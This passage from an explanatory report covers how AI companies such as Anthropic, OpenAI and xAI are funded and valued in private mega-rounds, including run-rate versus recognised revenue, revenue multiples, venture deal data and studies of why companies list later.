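# Private Mega-Rounds, Sovereign Wealth Funds and the Valuation of AI Companies

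## How private companies are funded and priced

A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. It can still raise money by selling shares to investors it chooses, in negotiated deals called funding rounds. A mega-round is a single private round of $100 million or more. The largest rounds of 2026 were hundreds of times that size. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and within days it had sent US regulators a draft of its stock market listing documents.

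Much of the money for such rounds comes from outside the venture capital firms that traditionally backed young technology companies. Sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, have bought into AI companies, as have asset managers, which invest other people's money through mutual funds, index funds or hedge funds. People disagree about whether the prices these investors pay have outpaced the companies' revenue, partly because they use "valuation" and "revenue" to mean several different things.

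### From founders' savings to late-stage rounds

Most start-ups begin with the founders' savings and small sums from people who know them. A deal with friends and family is usually $10,000 to $50,000, according to *Early-Stage Investors* (2024), a guide for founders from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales. Angel investors come next. They are wealthy individuals, many of them former founders, who often pool their money to invest $200,000 to $400,000 in a company.

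Venture capital funds take over once the company has something to show. A venture capital firm raises a fund from outside investors such as pension funds and university endowments, buys stakes in perhaps a few dozen companies, and usually takes a seat on their boards. It invests in lettered rounds. In a glossary, SEC staff (2024) describe Series A as money for a company with its first customers, Series B as money to expand production, and Series C and later rounds as late-stage money, often for a company preparing to list its shares. Anthropic's round of May 2026 was its Series H (Willison, 2026). In AI finance, a late-stage round is a private fundraising in which a company that already has products and sales raises as much as companies once raised by listing their shares.

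A venture fund typically lasts at least ten years. Its managers spend the first few years buying stakes and the rest looking after them, selling them and returning the proceeds to the fund's investors. They expect many of these investments to disappoint. In *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms and found that the average firm looks at 200 companies a year and invests in four. Their most common measure is the multiple of money returned, so $10 million that becomes $50 million is a multiple of five. Few calculate what a company's future cash flows are worth today, the method that business schools teach, and 20% do not forecast cash flows at all. They ranked a company's valuation fifth among the factors they consider, and third for later-stage deals.

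Valuation matters more in later funding rounds because investors have less room for error. Someone who invests when a company is worth $5 million can lose everything on most of their investments and still do well, because one company that grows to $5 billion can return up to a thousand times the money invested in it (less in practice, because new shares issued in later rounds reduce earlier investors' stakes). Someone who invests at $100 billion only doubles their money if the company reaches $200 billion. Late-stage investors therefore count on a smaller gain, which they hope will be more likely and come sooner.

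### Getting the money out

Young companies rarely pay dividends, so investors make a profit by selling their shares. Private shares are harder to sell than listed ones. The SEC's *Exit Strategies and Liquidity* (2024) explains that holders may resell them only by registering the sale with the SEC or qualifying for a legal exemption. Investors usually exit when the company lists on a stock exchange, merges with or is sold to another company, or, if things go badly, is wound up and its assets are sold. Venture funds mostly buy preferred shares, which carry rights that common shares lack. One is a liquidation preference, which entitles the funds to get their money back before common shareholders do if the company is sold or wound up.

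In an initial public offering, or IPO, a company sells shares on a stock exchange for the first time. An American company must first file a prospectus, the S-1, which describes the business and gives its accounts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, covers both new shares, whose proceeds go to Anthropic, and shares sold by some existing holders, from which Anthropic receives nothing. Other holders may be subject to a lock-up, a period after the listing during which they have agreed not to sell. Once trading starts, the market price multiplied by the number of shares gives the company's market capitalisation, the public counterpart of the valuation in a private round.

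Holders can also cash out before a company lists. In a secondary sale, an early investor or employee sells existing shares to another investor. Carta's *The secondary market, explained* (2026) describes this as a way for staff to turn pay in shares into money. Companies sometimes organise such sales for many holders at once through a tender offer. Milanesi (2019), in a Stanford law paper, wrote that until a few years earlier companies had generally used private tender offers as a one-off or as a prelude to an IPO, but that by then more of them were planning and managing such sales over the long term. If insiders can sell without a listing, they have less reason to push for one.

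### Headline valuation

A private company's headline valuation, which investors also call the post-money valuation, is the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares, including the ones it has just sold. If a company with 900 million shares sells 100 million new ones at $100 each, it raises $10 billion and now has a billion shares, so its headline valuation is $100 billion. The new investors own a tenth of the company. Its value before their investment, called the pre-money valuation, is $90 billion.

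Confusing pre-money and post-money valuations changes how much of the company an investor is thought to own. In the SEC's example, an investor puts $250,000 into a company at a $1 million valuation. The investor gets 20% of the company if the $1 million excludes the new money, and 25% if it includes it. The share count used in a valuation can also include more than the shares people hold today. The law firm Perkins Coie gives the example of a start-up whose founders hold 4 million shares and which has set aside 2 million more for staff options. At $0.50 a share, its pre-money valuation is $3 million, and a third of that is for option shares that may not belong to anyone yet.

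By Anthropic's figures, new investors put in $65 billion at a headline valuation of $965 billion, so they bought about 6.7% of the company and valued it at $900 billion before their investment. The headline valuation is the price they paid per share multiplied by the total number of shares. This treats every share as worth as much as the newest preferred shares, an assumption that *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) found to inflate the valuations of most of the companies it studied.

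### Four ways to count revenue

Recognised revenue is the sales a company books in a given period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue or ARR, is a projection of yearly revenue made by scaling up a recent month or quarter. Companies have a good deal of freedom in how they calculate it, and some add up the value of contracts for the coming twelve months instead.

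Anthropic's method of calculating its run-rate became public in May 2026 through a Reuters Breakingviews column that Willison quoted. The company multiplies its last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription income. A company with $3 billion of usage sales in 28 days and $500 million a month from subscriptions would report a run-rate of $39 billion plus $6 billion, or $45 billion. Subscribers tend to stay from month to month, but customers who pay by use can cut back the next day, and multiplying by 13 doesn't account for that.

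For a fast-growing company, the run-rate is far above the year's actual sales. According to 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese-language account of Bloomberg's reporting in October 2026, Bloomberg saw documents that put Anthropic's recognised revenue for 2025 at about $4.6 billion, when its stated run-rate had passed $9 billion. Growth during the year explains most of the gap. Anthropic's run-rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. If it had risen in a straight line, the year's sales would have been $5 billion, and if it had grown by the same percentage every month, they would have been about $3.6 billion. The actual figure lies between the two. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, similarly expected about $35 billion of revenue for the whole of 2026 and a run-rate of around $70 billion by the end of the year.

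The other distinction concerns sales through partners. Gross revenue counts everything the customer pays, while net revenue leaves out the reseller's share. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share. If the provider keeps $20, Anthropic shows revenue of $100 and OpenAI $80, and both have $80 left. Accounting rules allow either method, depending on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, pointed out that Anthropic kept to the gross method in its S-1.

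In September 2026, many news outlets reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as $70 billion. Mills found that the company's own figure was $50 billion, and that the higher number came from an attempt to restate it using Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the two companies on the same basis. According to Bloomberg, investors who tried the conversion themselves concluded that they did not have enough information to do it accurately.

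### The revenue multiple

A company's revenue multiple is its valuation divided by its annual revenue, and it is a common measure of how expensive the company is. The multiple depends heavily on which revenue figure is used. Anthropic's S-1 shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Together with the 2025 total, that implies sales of roughly $19.7 billion in the twelve months to June. The company gave its run-rate as $47 billion in May and as about $81 billion at the end of October, the latter according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At a valuation of $965 billion, the multiple is about 49 using twelve-month sales, 21 using the May run-rate and 12 using the October run-rate.

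| Anthropic's revenue | Amount | Multiple at $965 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised, calendar 2025 | about $4.6 billion | about 210 |
| Recognised, twelve months to June 2026 | about $19.7 billion | about 49 |
| Run-rate, May 2026 | $47 billion | about 21 |
| Run-rate, end of October 2026 | about $81 billion | about 12 |

A critic can quote the multiple of 210 and a promoter the multiple of 12, and both are calculated correctly. The multiple of 21 is closest to the information buyers had in May, but it rests on a projection. Multiples also depend on whether revenue is gross or net. At any given valuation, OpenAI's multiple is 40% higher on revenue of $50 billion than on $70 billion, so a comparison between the two companies means little unless both revenues are measured on the same basis.

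### Why a company that loses money can be worth a great deal

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, almost five times its revenue. Of that, $72.4 billion was non-cash accounting charges for changes in the value of financial instruments. Without those charges, it would have lost about $8 billion.

A company that is losing money can still be valuable, because a share is a claim on all its future profits. Investors value that claim by discounting, which means counting a future dollar as worth less than a present one because it arrives later and may not arrive at all. Suppose a company will lose $5 billion a year for five years and then earn $20 billion a year forever, and an investor wants a 10% yearly return. At the end of the fifth year, those future profits will be worth $200 billion to the investor, which is about $124 billion today. The five years of losses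 come to about $19 billion in today's money, so the company is worth about $105 billion now, even though it has not yet made a profit.

Such a price depends heavily on forecasts. In the same calculation, the value drops to about $46 billion if the losses last ten years instead of five, and to about $43 billion if profits arrive on time but reach only $10 billion a year. The company's present accounts are the same in either case. Two careful investors can therefore look at the same revenue and disagree on the value by a factor of two or more, and a high multiple alone proves little.

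### What "valuations outrun revenue" can mean

The complaint that valuations have outrun revenue can be a claim about growth rates, about future profits or about what buyers are thinking.

In terms of growth rates, saying that prices have outrun revenue means that they have risen faster than sales. When that happens, a company's revenue multiple, its valuation divided by its revenue, goes up. If its valuation triples while its revenue quadruples, the multiple falls, and the price has not outrun revenue. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue run-rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by late August, 3.5 times as much. Prices would have had to rise by a larger factor over the same months to outrun revenue.

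A company's price can also exceed what any plausible future profit would support, even when its multiple is falling. A multiple that drops from 60 to 30 may still be twice what the eventual profits justify. Checking for this requires evidence on costs and margins as well as sales. The data firm PitchBook (2026) rated Anthropic's business the strongest of any AI company yet to list, but counted five gaps between what investors knew and what they would need to know to justify a $965 billion valuation, starting with how much of each sale remains after the cost of providing the service. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, told Bloomberg that arguments over run-rate figures distract from the real issue, which is how much actual revenue the two companies need to cover their spending and support valuations above $1 trillion.

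The most serious charge is that buyers pay only because they expect to resell at a higher price, which is what economists mean by a speculative bubble. This is a claim about buyers' beliefs, and it is easy to make without enough evidence. Every venture fund intends to resell, because it has to return money to its investors. Gompers and colleagues found that a fifth of venture capitalists forecast no cash flows, but that was before the AI boom, when their deals were mostly small and early. The charge depends on why the next buyer would pay more. Resale is ordinary investing if the company will be earning more by then, but if the next buyer is also relying only on a further resale, the price isn't based on the company's expected earnings.

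The claim about growth rates can be tested against deal records and company accounts. Share contracts, valuation models and the costs shown in company accounts provide evidence about future profits. Evidence on buyers' motives is more indirect and comes from studies of why companies stay private, the history of earlier bubbles, investor surveys and the first AI listings of 2026. Official stress scenarios estimate the damage a fall in prices would do.

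## Deal records of the move from early listings to very large private rounds

Deal records list share sales with their dates, sums and prices. When a company lists on a stock market, its prospectus contains a full record of the sale. For private rounds, data firms such as PitchBook and Crunchbase collect what they can from company announcements, regulatory filings and the press, and their records depend on what the company chooses to disclose. Deal records are good evidence of how much money companies raised and when, but poor evidence of why companies and investors made the deals.

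### Early venture capital and early listings

The first American venture capital firms handled small sums. American Research and Development Corporation, which Georges Doriot of Harvard Business School ran from Boston after the Second World War, invested $70,000 in the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation in 1957. Digital went public in 1966, and by the early 1970s the stake was worth more than $350 million. Pension funds mostly stayed out of venture capital until 1979, when the US Department of Labor clarified that such investments did not breach their duty of prudence. New money for venture funds grew from roughly $400 million in 1978 to more than $4 billion in 1986.

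Even then, a young company that needed tens of millions of dollars usually had to raise it on the stock market. Jeff Bezos founded the online bookseller Amazon in 1994, and the venture firm Kleiner Perkins invested $8 million in it in 1996. On 15 May 1997 Amazon went public, raising $54 million by selling 3 million shares at $18 each, at a market value of about $438 million. Its market value passed $2 trillion in 2024, so almost all of the increase came after ordinary investors could buy the shares.

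Amazon was three years old when it listed in 1997, while the median US technology company that listed that year was eight. These ages come from *Initial Public Offerings*, in which Ritter (2026), a finance professor at the University of Florida, compiles the age, sales and market value of US technology companies at their listings since 1980. Age is the year of listing minus the year of founding. The median fell to four in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom, when 370 technology companies listed.

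| Year | Technology listings | Median age in years | Median annual sales (2024 dollars) | Median market value (dollars of the year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 22 | 6.5 | $64 million | $64 million |
| 1997 | 174 | 8 | $41 million | $113 million |
| 1999 | 370 | 4 | $23 million | $493 million |
| 2004 | 61 | 8 | $92 million | $325 million |
| 2012 | 40 | 9.5 | $154 million | $686 million |
| 2021 | 126 | 12 | $234 million | $3.0 billion |
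| 2025 | 34 | 12 | $90 million | $3.0 billion |

The market values leave out direct listings, in which a company's existing shares start trading without a sale of new ones.

Between 1980 and 2007 the median age of technology companies at listing was never above nine years. Since 2017 it has been 11 or more in every year except 2023, when only nine listed and half of them had sales of $6.5 million or less. Companies have been waiting about four years longer to list than they did in the 1990s. Their size has changed far more, with the median market value at listing about 27 times higher in 2025 than in 1997, or about 13 times after inflation.

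Ritter's figures probably understate the delay because they include a company only once it lists, so one that has stayed private for fifteen years doesn't raise the median. They also leave out companies that went public by merging with a listed shell company, a popular route in 2021.

Google and Facebook belong to the years in between. Google was founded in 1998 and raised $25 million from Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia Capital in 1999. It listed in August 2004, raising about $1.7 billion at a market value of about $23 billion. Facebook, founded in 2004, raised $1.5 billion in a single private deal in January 2011 at a valuation of $50 billion. When it listed in May 2012, it raised $16 billion, about three quarters of what all technology listings raised that year. Its market value was about $104 billion counting staff share options and about $81 billion without them. Ritter leaves out these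 options when calculating market values, and names Facebook as a case where this makes the figure too low.

### The Vision Fund and the peak of 2021

In May 2017 the Japanese technology group SoftBank announced that investors had committed $93 billion to its first Vision Fund. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund promised up to $45 billion, SoftBank itself $28 billion and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala $15 billion. Apple and the chip designer Qualcomm were among the smaller backers. The fund would invest worldwide and over several years, but its commitments nearly matched the value of all US venture deals in 2017, which was $93.7 billion according to PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association's *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026).

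The SoftBank fund generally wrote cheques of $100 million or more. It put billions into Uber and into the office-rental company WeWork, whose attempt to list collapsed in 2019. A founder who could raise that much from one investor no longer needed the stock market to do so. US venture deals grew by 60% in 2018, to $149.7 billion, but it is unclear from the totals how much of that growth was due to SoftBank.

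US deal value peaked in 2021, when it doubled to $358.6 billion and interest rates were near zero. The *Q3 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2025) reported that hedge funds and other crossover investors, who buy both listed and private shares, joined 60% of mega-rounds in 2021. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, and by 2023 deal value had fallen by 54%.

Many companies that raised money at the peak have not recovered. The *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) found that 41% of unicorns (private companies valued at $1 billion or more) had not raised money since at least 2022. Shares in companies that last raised in 2021 now resell at a 59.1% discount, according to Dina's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (2026). At that discount, a company valued at $10 billion in 2021 would trade at about $4 billion. PitchBook calculates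 total private market value from each company's last known valuation, so it would still count that company at $10 billion until the company raises a new round.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

AI accounts for nearly all of the recovery in US venture deals since 2023. Deals outside AI totaled about $237 billion in 2021, $96 billion in 2023 and $110 billion in 2025.

| Period | All US venture deals | AI deals | AI share |
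|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $93.7 billion | $16.1 billion | 17% |
| 2020 | $176.1 billion | $49.8 billion | 28% |
| 2021 | $358.6 billion | $121.2 billion | 34% |
| 2022 | $236.6 billion | $84.1 billion | 36% |
| 2023 | $166.2 billion | $70.6 billion | 42% |
| 2024 | $215.2 billion | $115.8 billion | 54% |
| 2025 | $319.2 billion | $209.0 billion | 65% |
| January to June 2026 | $412.7 billion | $355.9 billion | 86% |
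| January to September 2026 | $515.8 billion | about $427 billion | 83% |

The last row combines the third-quarter AI share from NVCA (2026) with the total from *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). US venture deals in the first six months of 2026 totaled almost as much as all the technology IPOs from 1980 to 2025. By Ritter's count, those 3,365 IPOs raised $424.5 billion, not adjusted for inflation.

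Crunchbase's worldwide figures follow the same pattern. Riley (2026) reported in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* that venture funding totaled $440 billion in all of 2025, then $305 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $205 billion in the second. In the third quarter, AI companies raised $102 billion of the $159 billion total, or 64%, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). The AI share was 50% a year earlier.

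OpenAI and Anthropic account for all of the fall in start-up funding from $305 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $159 billion in the third. They announced $152 billion of rounds in the first quarter, $65 billion in the second and none in the third. Other start-ups raised about $153 billion, $140 billion and $159 billion in those quarters. Without the two companies, the total for the first half of 2026 would have been well below the $375 billion that start-ups raised in the second half of 2021.

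A few companies receive most of the money. In the first quarter of 2026, five US companies raised $195.6 billion, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). Without them, the US total drops by 73.2%, according to GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026). In the third quarter of 2025, by contrast, 18 companies received a third of world funding, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported from Crunchbase's data. Funding was less concentrated in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first two quarters. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, but together they received about a third of the total.

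US rounds under $100 million fell from 43.8% of deal value in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026, but their dollar value held roughly steady. They came to about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026, an annual pace of just over $100 billion. These totals suggest that mega-rounds have added to ordinary venture funding rather than replaced it. Some founders may still be worse off, since the number of deals worldwide fell by 23%.

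### The rounds of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI raised the best-known rounds. The sums and lead investors for 2026 come from the companies' announcements, except those for OpenAI's November round, which it has not announced.

| Company | Date | Sum | Headline valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Thrive Capital |
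| OpenAI | March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank |
| OpenAI | 31 March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | SoftBank, with Andreessen Horowitz, D. E. Shaw Ventures, MGX, TPG and T. Rowe Price |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | $11 billion, with up to $9 billion more expected | $1.25 trillion (reported) | not disclosed |
| Anthropic | 12 February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue |
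| Anthropic | 28 May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia |
| xAI | 6 January 2026 | $20 billion | $230 billion (reported) | no lead named |

The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) gives the sums and valuations of OpenAI's two earlier rounds. The November figures come from people who spoke to Bloomberg, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). If the round reaches $20 billion, its investors will own about 1.6% of the company, and the price they pay for that stake will set the valuation of the rest.

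The long investor lists give a misleading idea of who pays. OpenAI (2026) named more than two dozen institutions in its March announcement, including the asset managers BlackRock and Fidelity and Singapore's state investor Temasek. But Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of the $122 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Individuals investing through banks put in over $3 billion more, so all the other institutions together contributed less than $9 billion, about 7% of the round.

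Several investors also back more than one of the rivals. Fidelity and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed technology investor, invested in OpenAI's March round, the round Anthropic (2026) announced in May, and the round xAI (2026) announced in January. GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led Anthropic's February round after investing in its previous one. The three companies' valuations are therefore not wholly independent estimates of what an AI developer is worth.

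xAI's announcement contains no valuation. The research firm Sacra puts it at $230 billion. On 2 February, less than a month after the round closed, SpaceX agreed to acquire xAI for $250 billion, as S&P Global (2026) recorded. SpaceX paid entirely in its own shares, and Musk ran both companies, so the higher figure was not a price that an independent buyer paid in cash.

A rough comparison using these records suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations rose more slowly than their sales in 2026. First-quarter investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion and Anthropic at $350 billion before counting the new money, or $1.08 trillion together. By the end of May the two headline valuations added up to $1.82 trillion, 1.7 times as much, and part of the increase was the cash the companies had raised. You and Bye's estimate of the companies' combined revenue run-rate rose 3.5 times between the start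 of the year and late August. Valuations still rose less than revenue when measured from autumn 2025, when OpenAI's staff sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion and Anthropic raised money at $183 billion. From then, they rose 2.7 times.

Prices did not rise faster than revenue over those months, though they may already have been too high at the start. A private company's price also changes only when somebody buys shares, so OpenAI's stayed at $852 billion from March until November, regardless of how its business was doing.

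Anthropic and OpenAI have raised more before listing than earlier technology companies did. OpenAI's March round alone was twice what all technology IPOs raised in 2021, the record year in Ritter's tables. But neither company has stayed private for unusually long. Anthropic began in 2021 and filed its prospectus five years later, well below Ritter's current median of 12 years. OpenAI began in 2015 and plans to list in 2027, which would put it at the median.

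### Large rounds for companies with little or no revenue

Some of the new mega-rounds go to companies with little or nothing to sell, so they are not late-stage rounds. Safe Superintelligence raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and no company in the world raised more that quarter. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it with two colleagues in 2024. He said at the time that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, and that the company would do nothing else until it had built one.

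Walden Robotics, which builds two-armed wheeled robots for factories and warehouses, raised $300 million in July 2026, according to AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026). The company was founded that same year, and the deal counts as a seed round, the label for a company's first professional investment. The median US seed round in the first half of 2026 was about $3 million. Oratomic, a quantum computing company also founded in 2026, raised $300 million in the same month. Each company raised more than five times what Amazon raised at its IPO, or nearly three times as much after adjusting for inflation.

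A revenue multiple is useless for companies with almost no sales. Their investors are paying for the founders' skill and a small chance of a very large success, as seed investors always have. But a fund that loses $100,000 on each of fifty failed start-ups has lost $5 million, while Safe Superintelligence's backers have a thousand times that at risk in one company. Such deals are also no longer rare. Half of the money start-ups raised worldwide in the third quarter went to companies founded since 2022, though some of these do have substantial sales.

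### Gaps in the databases

The totals above include money that had been announced but not necessarily received. Crunchbase credited OpenAI and Anthropic with $217 billion in the first half of 2026, the sum of their three headline figures of $122 billion, $30 billion and $65 billion. OpenAI described its round as "committed capital", and $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Anthropic's $65 billion includes $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier. So about $50 billion of Crunchbase's $510 billion for the half-year, roughly a tenth, was either conditional or not newly promised.

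Double counting can also inflate growth figures. PitchBook and NVCA reported that Anthropic's valuation rose by 157% in three months, from $350 billion to $900 billion, both before new money. Measured from $380 billion, which includes the $30 billion the company received in the meantime, the increase was 137%. That is closer to what a February investor gained on paper.

Some investors pay partly in computing capacity. According to press reports in 2023, much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI took the form of cloud computing purchases rather than cash. A database that records only "$10 billion" omits this distinction. A company can't use computing credits to pay salaries or buy from a rival supplier, and their value depends on the provider's list prices. Headline totals can also include an undisclosed amount of debt. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia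 Backing* (2026) noted that xAI did not say how much of its $20 billion was borrowing.

The databases also disagree with one another and revise their own figures. KPMG's *Q1 2026 Venture Pulse* (2026) gave a world total of $330.9 billion for the first quarter of 2026, while Crunchbase gave $305 billion. For the third quarter, KPMG's total was $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026), and Crunchbase's was $159 billion. PitchBook and NVCA first put US deal value in 2025 at 8% below the 2021 peak, but six months later their figures implied it was 11% below. Differences of this size matter little when totals double, but they are reason enough to ignore small quarterly changes.

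Undisclosed terms cause a more serious bias, because companies have more reason to hide bad news than good. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan, writing in PitchBook and NVCA's mid-2026 monitor, observed that undisclosed terms remain unusually common among start-ups without a strong AI story. Rounds with undisclosed terms often have a flat or lower valuation, or give new investors special protection against losses. If those rounds drop out of the valuation data, the published medians describe mainly the companies that are doing well. A headline valuation can also stay high because new investors received rights that earlier shareholders lack, which nobody can detect from the sum and date alone.

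## Studies of why technology companies list later

Economists have mainly proposed that companies now list later because new rules made it more expensive to be listed, because small companies now gain more by selling themselves to large ones, or because private money became so plentiful that companies can put off listing. Most of their studies cover all American companies or all venture-backed ones, and the data usually stop years before the AI boom.

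### The fall in American listings

The number of companies on US stock exchanges fell from 8,025 in 1996 to 4,102 in 2012. *The U.S. listing gap* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2017) compares the United States with other countries to judge how unusual this was. Its model predicts how many listed companies a country should have per million people, given its income and how well its laws protect shareholders against insiders. It predicted about 9,500 listed companies for the United States in 2012, or 5,400 more than there were. A shortage of new listings accounts for 54% of this gap. The other 46% comes from companies leaving the exchanges, mostly because another company bought them.

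Doidge, Karolyi and colleagues (2025), in *Are There Too Few Publicly Listed Firms in the US?*, extended the comparison to 2023 and found a gap of 7,162 companies. The United States then had 12.9 listed companies per million people, against 24.5 in other developed countries. But the total value of listed American companies had tripled since 1996 after inflation, and companies with more than 10,000 employees were more likely to be listed than before 1996. The gap largely reflects a shortage of small listed companies, so it is weak evidence that very large ones avoid the stock market.

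The gap predates the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which many commentators blamed for it. It was already statistically significant in 1999 and had reached 2,677 companies by 2002. The act imposed stricter accounting and governance rules on listed companies after a series of corporate scandals.

### Selling to a larger company

In *Where Have All the IPOs Gone?*, Gao, Ritter and Zhu (2013) counted an average of 310 American IPOs a year from 1980 to 2000 and only 99 a year from 2001 to 2012. Listings by small companies, those with annual sales below $50 million in 2009 dollars, fell from 165 a year to 28, while listings by larger companies fell from 145 to 71. Companies raised about $28 billion a year in both periods, adjusted for inflation.

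Gao and colleagues argue that speed has become more important. A small company with a good product could once grow at its own pace, but now a competitor may take the market first. A large company can sell the product sooner through its existing staff and customers, so it can afford to pay more for the small company than stock market investors would. Among small companies that had listed in the previous three years, the share losing money was below 60% in every year from 1980 to 1997 and above 60% in every year after that.

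They also used a regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to explain the number of IPOs each quarter. A steady downward trend accounted for part of the fall, while the Sarbanes-Oxley Act accounted for almost none. The trend is consistent with their explanation, but it would also reflect anything else that changed gradually over those decades, such as the growth of private capital. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is largely indirect.

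Their argument also depends on how one counts acquisitions. Suppose that 25 of every 100 start-ups list and another 25 are acquired. Acquisitions then make up half of all exits. If only 3 list in a later period and 25 are still acquired, acquisitions make up 89% of exits, though no more start-ups are being acquired than before. Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2018), in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, followed start-ups from their first venture round and found this pattern, in which the share acquired stayed roughly flat while the share that remained private and independent grew.

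### Easier private fundraising after 1996

Ewens and Farre-Mensa attribute part of that change to the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of October 1996. Until then, a start-up selling shares privately had to comply with the securities laws of every state in which one of its investors lived. The Act removed this requirement for sales to accredited investors, who are institutions and people with a high income or net worth. Before the Act, venture capital and private equity funds with more than 100 investors also had to register with the SEC and disclose their holdings regularly, as mutual funds do. The Act exempted larger funds from registering if all their investors were institutions or wealthy individuals.

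A simple comparison of the years before and after the Act would mislead, because the internet boom began at about the same time. Ewens and Farre-Mensa therefore compared late-stage rounds with early-stage ones from 1994 to 1998. Young start-ups tend to raise small sums from nearby investors, so the Act should have made little difference to them. Late-stage companies need more money from more places and should have gained more, and they did:

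- The chance that a late-stage round included an investor from another state rose by 4.5 percentage points more than it did for early-stage rounds.
- The chance that a late-stage round ranked among the largest quarter of all rounds rose by 6.2 points more.
- Late-stage funds grew by 43% more than early-stage funds.

The increase in out-of-state investment appeared only in states that had not already brought their laws into line with other states' laws. When Ewens and Farre-Mensa pretended that the Act had passed one or two years earlier, they found no effect. All these results held when they left out information technology companies, so the internet boom is unlikely to explain them.

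This is good evidence that the Act increased the supply of private money, but the link from more private money to fewer listings is less certain. Among start-ups that raised more than $150 million within seven years of their first round, 83% of those first funded before 1997 had gone public by then, compared with 42% of those first funded from 1997 onwards. NBER's *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs* (2020), a summary of the same research, reports that 26% of companies first funded in 1994 went public, compared with only 2 to 3% of those first funded in 2000 or later. The 1994 group matured during the dot-com boom, when investors were eager to buy technology companies, while the 2000 group matured during the crash that followed. In 2018 Ewens and Farre-Mensa called deregulation a "key driver" of the decline, but in the next version of their paper (2019) they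 called the Act "one of a number of factors".

They also tested whether companies stay private because their founders want to. Venture funds generally want a listing so they can sell their shares, while founders often want to keep control. If founders' preferences matter, companies whose founders kept a larger stake should list less often. In the raw data, these companies list slightly more often, probably because the most promising start-ups can raise money without giving up many shares.

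Ewens and Farre-Mensa used differences between states in the supply of venture money to separate the two effects. Public pension funds with many political appointees on their boards tend to favour local investments. In states where such funds were large, founders could bargain for better terms and kept more of their companies, and those companies were less likely to list or be sold within seven years. The method is valid only if the pension money affected listings solely through the founders' stakes. The money could also have let companies postpone a listing by making more funding available later, although the calculation does allow for the total each company raised.

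Some founders may also want to keep details of their business secret. One hypothesis in *The Puzzle of Disappearing IPOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) is that companies came to rely more on ideas and software, which competitors can learn about from the documents that listed companies must publish. This could apply to AI developers, whose rivals would be interested in their profit margins and spending on computing power.

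Plentiful private money is the explanation that best fits the large AI developers. Gao and colleagues' argument concerns small companies, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act came too late to have started the decline. But the AI rounds are much larger than anything in the studies. According to the NBER, American start-ups at least four years old raised a total of $1.3 billion in 1995 and $33 billion in 2015. Anthropic raised about twice the 2015 total in its May 2026 round alone. The 1996 Act helps explain why a company can legally raise so much privately, but not why investors want to put so much into so few companies.

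### The limit on the number of shareholders

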